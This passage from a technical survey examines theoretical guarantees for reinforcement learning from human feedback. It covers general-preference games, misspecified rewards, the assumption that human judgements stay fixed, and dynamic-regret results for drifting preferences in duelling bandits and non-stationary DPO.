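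Even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, a policy with a higher average reward can lose most comparisons against one with a lower average. Suppose one policy always gives an answer with reward 0.69, while another gives an answer with reward 2.20 a third of the time and reward 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.73. The first policy beats the second 50.5% of the time. A guarantee for the game therefore does not necessarily carry over to the earlier objective. Ye and colleagues note that replacing P in the game with its log-odds would recover the earlier objective under Bradley-Terry, and that their proof techniques need only slight changes to handle this version.

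Munos and colleagues also give an algorithm, Nash-MD, that computes the equilibrium when P is known. Each step mixes the current policy with the reference policy and then raises the probability of answers that beat the mixture. After T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. These are steps of computation, and the theorem doesn't bound the number of labels needed to learn P.

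### Learning the game from comparisons

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give that count in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They measure a policy's shortfall as 1/2 minus its value against the opponent that does best against it. Their algorithm extends the first Xiong paper's design, which pairs a main policy with an enhancer. In each round, it fits a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood and uses the equilibrium under P̂ as the main policy. The enhancer is the opponent whose comparison with the main policy is most uncertain.

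The proof follows that of Xiong and colleagues but uses an eluder coefficient d in place of the determinant argument. The learner needs about 2d rounds. With T rounds and N candidate preference functions, each batch contains 18T · log(2TN/δ)/ε² comparisons, so the total is about 72d² · log(4dN/δ)/ε². For d = 100, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the total is about 1.6 billion comparisons.

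The formula has no explicit factor that grows as the judge becomes more decisive, because value in the game is a win probability, which the learner never converts into a reward. Such a factor can still enter through d. When Ye and colleagues apply their uncertainty measure to a linear Bradley-Terry reward, their bound on the measure includes a factor of 1 + e^B, where B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector.

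A fixed dataset must cover more here than in the reward setting, because it needs informative comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues doubt that any real dataset has them. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7B and 2B versions of Google's Gemma model, which suggests that answers from one can be extremely unlikely under the other.

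In their experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model for three online rounds, using best-of-four selection in place of the enhancer. A gold judge preferred its answers to those of an offline competitor 78% of the time, and it scored 17.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 for the competitor. Both competitors in the study trained offline, so the gain may come entirely from the online data and is weak evidence about the value of dropping the reward.

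Wu and colleagues improved the regret to logarithmic with greedy sampling. Their bound for general preferences is e^(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ), up to a constant, where d is now the eluder dimension of the preference class. The argument for rewards also works for preferences because win rates also lie between 0 and 1, which keeps equilibrium policies as close to the reference policy as Gibbs policies are. As with the Bradley-Terry result, the stated exponent may be too small. Lee and colleagues, whose model is described below, give a factor of e^(9/β), which is about 8,100 at β = 1 and 10³⁹ at β = 0.1.

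Exponential delay can actually occur with simple methods. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which INPO, a standard iterative method that samples from its own recent policies, stays a constant distance from equilibrium. At β = 0.01, this happens with probability at least one half as long as the batch size times the number of rounds is below about 9 billion. The paper's algorithm, BENPO, removes the exponential factor by exploring deliberately. Its regret is of order d · log(TN/δ)/β, but it must compute exact equilibria and search all possible answers for the most uncertain one.

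Their other algorithm, ENPO, works without computing an equilibrium or using a preference model. Its regret over T rounds grows like √T, but round t uses on the order of t³ labels. Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε⁸ labels, far more labels than Ye and colleagues need. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch size.

A simplified version of ENPO outperformed INPO and XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. Averaged over three training runs, its best setting scored 47.9 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, against 45.8 for INPO's best setting and 40.8 for XPO. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 55.1, 50.8 and 45.3. But the training labels came from a reward model, which scores each answer separately and so can't represent cyclic preferences. The results therefore support the training method but don't test it on the cyclic preferences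 that motivated the game.

### A matrix in place of a reward

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, look for a middle ground between an arbitrary preference function and a linear reward. In the version for which they prove logarithmic-type regret,

P(x, a, a′) = σ( φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, a′) ).

The learner is given the d features in φ but not the d × d matrix Θ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means swapping the two answers flips the sign of the score, so the two win probabilities add up to one.

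Two features can represent the three-answer cycle. We place the answers 120 degrees apart on a circle and let Θ be a 90-degree rotation, scaled so that each answer beats the next with probability 2/3. If one of the features is a constant, the model also includes every linear Bradley-Terry reward. This more general model has more parameters to learn. With 100 features, Θ has 4,950 free entries, compared with 100 for a linear reward.

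The main theorem shows that a small error in Θ does little harm, for a reason that doesn't depend on the Gibbs formula. Let X be the shortfall of the equilibrium policy π̂ for the estimated matrix. An opponent can exploit π̂ only where the estimate is wrong. Every policy ties with itself under any skew-symmetric matrix, so an opponent identical to π̂ gains nothing, and the gain from exploiting the error is at most proportional to the error times the opponent's distance from π̂. But the penalty makes distance expensive. The best opponent's squared distance from π̂ is at most 2X/β. Combining the two facts bounds X by a multiple of error · √(X/β), plus a smaller term in the squared error, and solving for X gives

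X ≤ ¼ · (1 + 1/(2β)) · (mean squared error).

The error here is the length of the vector we get by applying the error in Θ to the features of an answer from π̂. At β = 0.1, the factor in front is only 1.5. The argument works for any strongly convex penalty, so fast rates are not limited to KL.

To turn this into a regret bound, Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose answers vary in every feature direction. Let C_min be the average squared feature value in the direction that this policy covers worst. Greedy sampling, with the second answer from the exploration policy, then has regret of order

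d⁴ · (log T)² / (β · C_min) or d² · √T · log T / √C_min,

whichever is smaller, apart from a factor for the slope of the logistic curve. This replaces the exponential factor with a high power of d, because C_min can't exceed 1/d. With ten features, the best possible coverage and β = 1, the bound falls below T only after about 30 million rounds, even if we set the hidden constant and the slope factor to 1. For problems with many features and few labels, they analyse a learner that explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret depends on the rank of Θ instead of explicit powers of d, but it grows like √T and depends more heavily on C_min.

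They argue that sampling from several models or at several temperatures provides something like the required variety. This is plausible for broad features such as length or tone, but nobody has measured C_min for the thousands of features in a language model.

### When every candidate reward is wrong

General preference functions remove one source of error, but the learner still has to search a class that contains the truth. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the class doesn't contain it. In this setting there is a true reward R*, and the learner observes noisy ratings of single answers. Each candidate in the class has a largest error over all prompts and answers, and the misspecification ζ is the smallest of these largest errors.

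The learner fits a reward by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty, as in the earlier optimistic algorithms. It also adds ζ itself to the bonus, so that the optimistic estimate stays above the true reward even though no candidate is exactly right. The regret is then at most of order

(1/β) · [ d · log(NT/δ) + T · ζ² ],

where d is again an eluder dimension. With ζ = 0 this is the logarithmic bound for optimistic learning. With any other fixed ζ, the second term grows linearly with T. For d = 100, a million candidates and ζ = 0.1, it overtakes the first after about 300,000 rounds.

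Dividing by T gives a bound on the average shortfall that never falls below about ζ²/β, however much data is collected. For ζ = 0.1, that limit is 0.01 when β = 1 and 0.1 when β = 0.1. To guarantee a shortfall of 0.01 at β = 0.1, the best candidate must be within about 0.03 of the true reward everywhere.

The loss itself can grow linearly, not just the bound in the proof. In the earlier example at β = 1, a learner that overestimated the reward difference between two answers by 0.1 lost 0.0012 per round. If every candidate overestimates the difference by at least that much, a learner that uses their Gibbs policies loses at least 0.0012 in every round, or at least 1,200 over a million rounds. The penalty does reduce the loss, because without it an error of ζ can cause a loss of up to 2ζ per round.

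ζ is a very strict measure for a language model. A single strange answer that every candidate misjudges by 0.5 makes ζ at least 0.5, even if no policy would ever give that answer. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, although developers have no obvious way to find it out. Hong and colleagues suggest running several copies with different guesses and selecting among them, at some extra cost. For problems with H steps, such as long conversations, the misspecification term in their bound grows like H³, so ten steps multiply it by about 1,000.

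The theorem does not cover the three-answer cycle, because the cycle has no true reward from which to measure ζ. A Bradley-Terry model of the cycle is wrong by at least 1/6 about some win probability. Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work, and the online guarantees for general preferences assume that the model class contains the true preferences. Neither line of work therefore gives a guarantee when the judges' preferences are cyclic and the learner's pairwise model is slightly wrong.

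### What the preference function leaves out

The table compares these results with the first guarantee for the KL-regularised loop.

| Result | Hidden reward | Transitivity | Realizability | Linearity | Fixed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed: one weight vector θ* |
| Munos and colleagues | Dropped | Dropped | Not needed, P is known | Dropped | Assumed: one known P |
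| Ye and colleagues | Dropped | Dropped | Assumed | Dropped | Assumed: one P* |
| Wu and colleagues, general preferences | Dropped | Dropped | Assumed | Dropped | Assumed: one P* |
| Lee and colleagues | Dropped | Dropped | Assumed | Bilinear in known features | Assumed: one matrix Θ |
| Nan and colleagues | Dropped | Dropped | Assumed, for policies (ENPO) or preferences (BENPO) | Dropped | Assumed: one P* |
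| Hong and colleagues | Assumed | Assumed | Relaxed to an error of ζ | Dropped | Assumed: one reward R* |

The last column follows from each paper's model of feedback. In the four online papers on general preferences, the label in every round is a coin flip whose probability depends only on the prompt and the two answers. Hong and colleagues model each rating as R*(x, a) plus zero-mean noise, with the same R* in every round.

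"General" here means that P can assign any win probability to any pair, as long as the probabilities for the two orders add up to one. But P depends only on x, a and a′. Suppose people prefer a formal answer to a chatty one 67% of the time in January, but only 40% of the time in June, after months of using a chatty model. P can't return both numbers for the same inputs. A learner that pools equal amounts of data from the two months would estimate about 53.5%, which doesn't match the preference rate in either month.

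An answer's win rate in the game, P(a ≻ π), changes with the opposing policy π, which is easy to confuse with a change in judgement. In the cycle, A wins 67% of the time against a policy that always gives B and 33% against one that always gives C. Nan and colleagues therefore describe the learning objective as nonstationary. But the probability that one given answer beats another stays the same, and only the mix of opposing answers changes.

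If the prompt x included the date or a description of the deployed model, P could return different probabilities in January and June, but the prompts would no longer fit the setup in Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, who draw prompts from one fixed distribution and evaluate the policy on that same distribution. Dates arrive in order and never repeat, so January's prompts would not be a sample from June's distribution. A description of the deployed model would be worse, because the learner would change the distribution of prompts each time it updated its policy.

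## Where the proofs need preferences to stay fixed

Each labelled comparison in the loop consists of two answers and a verdict on them. In round t, the probability of a complete record is

d(x) · π_t(a|x) · π′_t(a′|x) · P(y | x, a, a′),

where d is the distribution of prompts, π_t and π′_t are the policies that supply the two answers, and y is the label. The policies carry the subscript t because the learner replaces them as it trains. The last factor has no subscript. In all the theorems so far, a given pair of answers has the same win probability in every round.

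The data could change in two ways. In an answer shift, the policies change, so the judge sees different pairs. In a judgement shift, P itself changes, so the probability of each verdict on the same pair changes. The theorems allow for answer shift, and each bound includes a term that accounts for it, such as the number of features d, the coverability C_cov, the eluder dimension or the factor e^(2/β), but no bound includes a term for judgement shift.

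### Why old labels stay useful when only the answers change

Suppose a learner has comparisons of answers from its starting policy and wants a reward model that is accurate on answers from its current policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, obtain one without collecting new labels. They multiply the loss on each old comparison by an importance weight, which is the probability of the record under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The prompt distribution and the win probability appear in both and cancel, leaving

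[π(a|x) · π(a′|x)] / [reference(a|x) · reference(a′|x)].

The learner weights each pair by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. It has access to both policies, so it can compute this ratio exactly. A pair that is ten times as likely under the current policy gets a weight of ten.

Ackermann and colleagues use the weights against overoptimisation, in which a policy's score under the reward model keeps rising while people find its answers no better, or even worse. If no reward model in the class is perfect, training on the starting policy's answers favours the model that fits those answers best, at the expense of later ones, even with unlimited labels. With the weights, the learner approaches the best model in the class for the current answers, and the bound on the statistical error is proportional to the largest weight. The method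 did significantly better than standard RLHF and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

The KL penalty limits these weights. With rewards between 0 and 1, each answer contributes a factor of at most e^(1/β), so the weight for a pair is at most e^(2/β).

The cancellation fails if the judges have changed. In the earlier example, people preferred a formal answer to a chatty one 67% of the time in January and 40% of the time in June. To represent June's preferences, a January label in which the formal answer won needs an extra factor of 0.40/0.67, or about 0.6, and a label in which it lost needs a factor of 0.60/0.33, or about 1.8. The learner can't calculate these factors from its policies and would need June labels on similar pairs. The KL penalty doesn't limit the factors, because it restricts only the policy.

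The theorems give a strong guarantee under answer shift. The learner's choices determine its data, so it could settle on a policy that looks best only on that data. In a counterexample by Xie and colleagues, refitting returns the same policy each round even though that policy is far from the best. The guarantee for XPO rules out this outcome in the long run, because it bounds the gap to the best of all policies, including those whose typical answers no judge has seen yet.

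A guarantee of this kind is possible because every label on a pair is evidence about the same win probability, whichever policy produced the pair. If an old dataset has too few of the relevant pairs, exploration can supply more. But once the labelers' judgements shift, the old labels on those pairs are misleading.

Exploration bonuses would not reveal a change in preferences. The uncertainty measure that Xiong and colleagues use depends only on the features of the pairs compared so far, not on the verdicts. In the earlier example with length and politeness, the judges could stop preferring longer answers and the enhancer would keep generating answers that differ in politeness. The uncertainty measure in the eluder dimension also leaves out the observed labels.

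### What has to stay constant

RLHF took its notion of reward from optimal control, where a cost such as energy use is a fixed function of the situation and the action. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that human preferences are not fixed in this way because they change with experience. They identify an unstated premise of RLHF, that a reward function can still be an effective training target when preferences change. The proofs rely on this premise in five places.

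Realizability requires the learner's class to contain a single true function, such as the preference function P* in the work of Wu and colleagues. Containing each round's reward separately would not be enough. If the reward could be any of N candidates in each of T rounds, there would be N^T possible reward histories, and a bound proportional to the logarithm of the class size would grow linearly with T, as T · log N. Earlier labels might also reveal nothing about the next round's reward.

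The proofs also require each label to be independent of the past, given the prompt and the two answers, a condition that Wang and colleagues state explicitly. Because a comparison gives a single bit, this means that no earlier event may change a pair's win probability, including which answers judges have already read and which models developers have deployed. The condition therefore excludes performative effects, as well as fatigue or habit within a labelling session. Lambert and colleagues note that preferences can shift while people label many examples in sequence, although training treats the labels as independent.

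These methods fit old and new labels together, with equal weight. Wu and colleagues' learner maximises the likelihood of every label since round 1, and XPO adds each new comparison to a growing dataset. Xiong and colleagues note that the Llama 2 project kept its initial open-source comparisons in the training mixture throughout. The fast rates depend on this pooling. In Wang and colleagues' proof, the bound on the squared error in round t shrinks like 1/(t − 1) because all t − 1 earlier ratings describe the same reward.

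Regret also compares the policy of every round with the same π*. If preferences change during training, the final choice among the trained policies depends on when the judges compare the validation answers. A policy that was nearly optimal in round 3 may be mediocre by round 300. A small average gap over T rounds would then no longer show that any of the policies suits the judges of the final round.

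Finally, the prompts come from one distribution d, and a policy's value is an average over d. This assumption can fail, as in Lambert and colleagues' example of a model trained mainly on English data that acquires multilingual users. An average shortfall of 0.005 can come from a shortfall of 0.5 on 1% of prompts. If those prompts later make up 20% of use, the average rises to at least 0.1. A change in prompts resembles answer shift in that the old labels remain correct, but the learner doesn't choose the prompts, and the KL penalty doesn't limit how much they change.

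### The cost of a moving reward

We can estimate how much a shift in judgement increases the learner's loss by adapting Wang and colleagues' proof for greedy sampling with ratings, although their paper does not consider this case. Let R*_t be the true reward in round t, and suppose the true rewards in any two rounds differ by at most ζ for every prompt and answer. Every R*_t is among the N candidates, and ζ now measures only change over time, not the best candidate's error as it did under misspecification. The loss in round t is the gap between the learner's policy and the best policy for R*_t.

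The proof's first step still holds because it concerns a single round. The loss is at most (1/β) · S_t, where S_t is the average of (R̂ − R*_t)² over answers from an intermediate Gibbs policy.

The second step pools the earlier ratings, and here the original argument breaks down. A candidate's excess error in round i is now measured against that round's true reward, R*_i. Freedman's inequality still gives

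sum over i < t of E_{π_i}[(R̂ − R*_i)²] ≤ 72L + 2 · (total excess error of R̂),

with L = log(4NT³/δ). With a fixed reward, the total excess error was at most zero. When the reward moves, no single candidate need match the truth in every round. We know only that R̂ fits the ratings at least as well as R*_t does. The average excess error of R*_t in an earlier round i is (R*_t − R*_i)², which is at most ζ². A second use of Freedman's inequality then bounds the total excess error by 2(t − 1)ζ² + 20L, and the right-hand side above becomes

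112L + 4(t − 1)ζ².

We still have to replace R*_i by R*_t on the left, which at most doubles the bound and adds 2ζ² per round. Dividing by t − 1 and moving to the intermediate policy, at a cost of e^(2/β), gives

S_t ≤ e^(2/β) · [ 224L/(t − 1) + 10ζ² ].

The first term in the brackets shrinks as ratings accumulate, but the second does not. Over T rounds the regret is at most

1/β + (224/β) · e^(2/β) · (1 + log T) · L + (10/β) · e^(2/β) · ζ² · T.

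The last term grows linearly in T, at a rate of order (1/β) · e^(2/β) · ζ² per round. With ζ = 0.1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the middle term after about 2.2 million rounds. This crossover doesn't depend on β, because both terms contain the factor (1/β) · e^(2/β).

The table shows how little the reward may move if the linear term is to stay below 0.01 per round.

| Penalty strength β | Linear term per round | Largest ζ that keeps it below 0.01 |
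|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 · ζ² | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 1,090 · ζ² | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 million · ζ² | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 49 billion · ζ² | 0.0000005 |

For Bradley-Terry comparisons, the same steps give a term of the same order with a larger constant. For general preferences, Wang and colleagues' bound has a factor of e^(3/β), and the extra term becomes (1/β) · e^(3/β) · ζ², where ζ is now the largest change in a win probability. That version also requires win probabilities to be bounded away from 0 and 1, because the maximum-likelihood loss has no upper limit.

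Much of this sensitivity comes from the proof. A policy that is exactly optimal for one round's reward loses at most ζ²/(2β) under another round's reward. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, which Wang and colleagues apply to estimation errors. At β = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.0005. The exponential factor appears because a greedy learner may have few ratings of some answers. Conflicting ratings from different rounds can then favour a candidate that is slightly better on common answers but badly wrong on a rare one.

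Even so, the loss can grow linearly in a simple case. Suppose the two answers have mean ratings of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 1. Halfway through a million rounds, A's mean rating rises to 0.9. At first, the learner still estimates A at about 0.8 and loses about 0.0012 per round. By the end, it has roughly as many new ratings of A as old ones, so its estimate has reached only 0.85 and it still loses about 0.0003 per round. The change adds about 290 to the total loss. If each rating is 0 or 1 and nothing changes, the same learner loses between 1 and 2 on average over the whole run. Doubling the length of the run, with the change still at the halfway point, doubles the loss from the change.

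After a single change, more data eventually helps. If this run continued indefinitely, the new ratings would outnumber the old ones, and the total effect of the change would level off at about 580. The effect grows linearly only if changes recur or come late in the run.

The bound holds whatever causes the changes, because Freedman's inequality allows each round's reward to depend on everything that happened before it. However, regret here is measured against the best policy for the judges as they are in round t. If deployment changes the judges, another policy might have produced judges who are easier to satisfy, and the bound does not account for that.

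### The case for treating judges as fixed

The assumption is often reasonable over a short period. A person can compare two answers in minutes, and a training run may last only weeks. Xiong et al. and Xie et al. each trained for three rounds, which would take less than a month at the weekly pace of Anthropic's early work. People are unlikely to change their minds in that time about whether a summary is accurate. According to Lambert et al., raters also generally receive detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritise. These should add stability, because raters who follow them apply the developers' criteria instead of their own tastes.

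These arguments are weaker for the training schedules in the theorems. Xiong and colleagues' online guarantee uses about 650 rounds when there are 100 features, which would take twelve and a half years at one round a week. Guidelines don't settle every case, and Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. The win probability can also change without anyone changing their mind. In the earlier group of three people with cyclic preferences, two prefer A to B. If the first person leaves, the probability that a random rater prefers A falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

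Preferences stay fixed when the labels come from a frozen AI judge, because each pair's win probability stays the same as long as the judge's weights, instructions and sampling settings do. Xie and colleagues mention larger language models as a common source of labels, which cost far less than human ones. A frozen judge can still break other assumptions. For example, a judge that always picks the higher-scoring answer has win probabilities of 0 and 1, which no Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards can produce.

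A guarantee for a frozen judge covers only the judge's reward, which may not match what people want. If the two rewards differ by at most ζ, a policy within ε of the best for the judge may be as much as ε + 2ζ from the best for people. More labels from the judge reduce only ε. ζ can grow during or after training if people's preferences change while the judge's stay the same.

Developers also face a conflict between keeping a judge frozen and keeping it accurate. A reward model used as a judge is trained on human labels for a particular set of answers. Ackermann and colleagues argue that it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from those answers, and a long training loop moves the policy far from them. Anthropic's weekly refreshes were partly a response to this problem. Refreshing the judge changes P, so a theorem that assumes one P no longer covers the whole run. If developers don't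 refresh the judge, the theorem still applies, but the judge may reflect people's preferences less and less accurately.

Experiments with a gold judge can't show whether the fixed-preference assumption fails for people. Xiong and colleagues used the same gold judge to label the training data and to score the trained models. Ackermann and colleagues credit this kind of set-up to Gao and colleagues, who used it to study overoptimisation without expensive human feedback. It suits studies of answer shift, but it fixes ζ at zero, so a method that would fail with changing judges can score as well as one that would cope with them. Using GPT-4 as a second evaluator doesn't solve this, because a single evaluation at the end of training can't show whether judgements changed during training.

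To detect a shift in people's judgement, researchers would have to ask people to compare the same pairs at several dates, with only some of the people using the deployed model in between. To measure how much a shift harms a given algorithm, they could change a simulated judge's reward partway through training.

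## Guarantees when preferences drift on their own

Some duelling-bandit algorithms have guarantees even when the judge's preferences change, as long as the changes are limited in number or size. These guarantees need a new measure of success because the best option may change over time. A version of DPO for drifting preferences also has a guarantee, but only for a fixed dataset.

### Comparing with the best choice in each round

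Dynamic regret adds up the gap between the learner's choice and the best choice for each round's preferences, across all rounds. The earlier theorems use static regret, which compares the learner's choice in every round with the same π*.

In a non-stationary duelling bandit, the probability P_t(a, b) that option a beats option b in round t can differ from round to round. If option w beats all the others in round t, the learner's regret for picking a and b is

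½ · [P_t(w, a) + P_t(w, b) − 1].

This is zero if both picks are w, and it is never more than ½.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) uses a two-option example to show why measuring regret against a single fixed option fails when preferences change. Option A always beats B in the first half of the run, and B always beats A in the second half. Suppose a learner picks A for both places in every round. Its regret against always picking A is zero. Its regret against always picking B is also zero, because it gains ½ per round in the first half and loses ½ per round in the second. Its static regret is therefore zero, even though it made the worst possible choice in half the rounds. Its dynamic regret is T/4 over T rounds, or 250,000 over a million.

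No learner can keep dynamic regret low if preferences may reverse without warning in every round. The theorems therefore assume a limit on the total change in preferences. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this limit a variational budget.

### Sudden switches and gradual drift

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) measures change in two ways. S is the number of times the win probabilities switch, counting the start as one switch. V is the total variation, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any pair's win probability since the previous round. The table gives the paper's bounds without constants and logarithms, for K = 10 options and T = 10⁶ rounds.

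| What the learner knows | Order of dynamic regret | With S = 10 or V = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of switches S | √(SKT) | 10,000 |
| Nothing about the switches | S · √(KT) | 32,000 |
| Total variation V | V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 46,000 |

Saha and Gupta also prove that no algorithm can improve on the rates in the first and third rows. The logarithmic factor is about 19 for a failure probability of 5%. If the hidden constant is 1, including this factor raises the first figure to 190,000 and the third to about 890,000. The third bound then guarantees nothing, because the largest possible regret is 500,000.

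Their algorithm runs two copies of EXP3, a standard bandit method, against each other. Each copy picks one of the two options to be compared and counts a win as its reward. EXP3 gives every option a weight, and the relative weight of an option that keeps losing shrinks exponentially. If the judges later came to like that option, its weight could take a very long time to recover. Saha and Gupta therefore add a small share of the total weight to every option in every round, so that its weight can recover quickly.

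The exponents in the third row come from balancing two sources of regret that depend on how much of the past the learner uses. The analysis divides the run into blocks of Δ rounds and compares the learner with one fixed option in each block. Learning adds about √(KΔ) regret per block, or T·√(K/Δ) in total. Changes in the best option within blocks add at most about VΔ in total. Longer blocks reduce the first total but increase the second, and the two are equal when Δ is T^(2/3) · K^(1/3) / V^(2/3). In the example, this is about 4,600 rounds, and each total is then about 46,000. A learner that pools all its old labels is in effect using a single block of a million rounds.

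In simulations with K = V = 10 and up to a million rounds, regret grew at the predicted rate of T^(2/3). A competing algorithm, REX3, performed similarly even though it has no guarantee for dynamic regret. The random drift in these simulations is probably much milder than the worst case.

### Counting only the changes that matter

S and V can both greatly overstate how hard the problem is. In an example from Kleine Buening and Saha, A beats both B and C 55% of the time in every round, while the result between B and C reverses each round. Both S and V are then about T, even though the learner should just keep choosing A.

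ANACONDA has dynamic regret of order √(S_w · T) for a fixed number of options, where S_w counts only changes of the winner. It doesn't need S_w as an input. It compares random pairs from a set of good options and drops an option once another has clearly outperformed it over some stretch of rounds. Dropped options may have improved since, so the algorithm retests them at random times. When no good options remain, it restarts from scratch.

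A change of winner may do little harm if the old winner remains almost as good as the new one. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) therefore studies significant shifts. A significant shift occurs once each of the K options has accumulated regret of at least √(Kn) over some stretch of n rounds since the last such shift. Until then, at least one option has been safe to choose throughout.

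They prove that a learner can't always exploit this safety. Their counterexample has three options and two possible states of preference:

- In one state, A always beats C, while A beats B and B beats C by a tiny margin.
- In the other state, all these results are reversed.

A coin toss decides the state in each round, so the judges' preferences don't depend on what the learner does. B is safe because it only ever loses by the tiny margin. Averaged over the coin tosses, every option beats every other exactly half the time. The learner would see the same labels if A or C were the safe option, so it can't use them to identify B. Any algorithm therefore has regret of at least T/8 in some version of the problem, even though no significant shift occurs.

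The counterexample is impossible under Bradley-Terry. If A's reward is barely above B's and B's is barely above C's, then A can't beat C every time. Suk and Agarwal prove a regret bound of order √(K(L + 1)T) log³T, where L is the number of significant shifts, which the learner doesn't know. They assume that the options can be ranked in each round so that preferences are at least as strong between options further apart, but no stronger than the sum of the steps between them. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies these conditions, even if its rewards change in every round. Assuming a hidden reward therefore helps when preferences drift, in a way that assuming a general preference function does not. But the logarithmic factor is again large. With ten options, no significant shifts and a hidden constant of 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about five billion rounds.

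ANACONDA and the 2023 results on significant shifts also assume that one option beats all the others in each round, which rules out the earlier three-answer cycle. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, instead rank options by their average win rate against the others, which is defined even in a cycle. Regret is then of order L^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), a worse rate.

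### Discounting old comparisons

A language model has too many possible answers for bounds that grow with K to be useful. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a linear model and adapts DPO to a dataset collected over a long period. In its Dynamic Bradley-Terry model, the reward r(x, a, t) depends on the time step t. The aim is to find a policy that does well under the reward at the current time, T.

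Their method, Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies the DPO loss of each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where t is the time of the label and γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

The guarantee covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from normalisation. It assumes a known limit B on the total distance that the optimal parameters travel. The reference policy's answers must vary in every feature direction, and every past time step must supply a similar number of comparisons. With n comparisons and γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), the shortfall in reward at time T is of order

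d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4).

Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, versus four times as many at the n^(−1/2) rate that is standard for fixed preferences. The proof splits the error into a learning part, caused by limited data, and a tracking part, caused by outdated labels. A smaller γ reduces the tracking part but leaves the learner with less usable data. If B grows in proportion to n, the bound does not shrink as data accumulate.

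Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat with simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one experiment, the reward model PairRM labelled the early comparisons, and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones and the test set. The switch came at step 51, 66 or 81, and the two models gave different labels to between 50% and 100% of the training pairs. They measured accuracy as the share of 500 test pairs on which the trained policy's implicit reward was higher for the answer ArmoRM preferred.

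NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy in all these conditions. Under strong drift, it beat methods that ignore time by up to 20 percentage points, far more than chance would explain with 500 pairs. When the judges disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. A late switch is so damaging for DPO because it weights all labels equally, and after a switch at step 81, only about 20% of the labels come from the new judge. With γ = 0.95, NS-DPO gives those labels about 65% of the total weight.

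In another experiment, preferences shifted gradually from American survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO had accuracies above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, but this made little difference. Adding the time step is therefore not a reliable remedy, at least for a model of this size.

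These tests measure how well a policy ranks existing answers, not whether people like the answers it writes. In another test, the reward switched from helpfulness to safety, and Son and colleagues used the time of the switch to calculate γ. Developers would rarely know that time.

Discounting also assumes that the newest judgements are the right ones to follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that people's moral judgements may be unstable between sessions, and recommends studying the same people over time. If their answers fluctuate around a constant view, discounting throws away useful data. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes a compromise in which the training objective follows current preferences but also penalises departures from earlier aligned policies.

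### The gap between drift theory and online RLHF

NS-DPO trains once on a fixed dataset, so its theorem doesn't cover a learner that collects new comparisons with each new policy. Son and colleagues expect the method to adapt easily to the online setting, but they don't analyse that case. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists adaptation to changing preferences as a subject for future research.

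Work from 2026 supplies several of the missing pieces separately:

- *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) studies rewards that are linear in d features, with weights that drift. It treats a short stretch of the run as a fixed problem with a slightly wrong reward model, but the learner receives numerical rewards.
- *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) bounds dynamic regret when users' tastes change, again with numerical rewards.
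- *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, includes a bound on KL-regularised dynamic regret. When the size of the problem is fixed and the learner uses an ideal window of past data, average regret vanishes if total variation grows more slowly than the number of episodes.
- *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses online comparisons and lets the labels deviate from the true reward within a total budget. The true reward itself stays fixed.

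None of these results combines comparisons, a KL penalty, online rounds and a changing reward.

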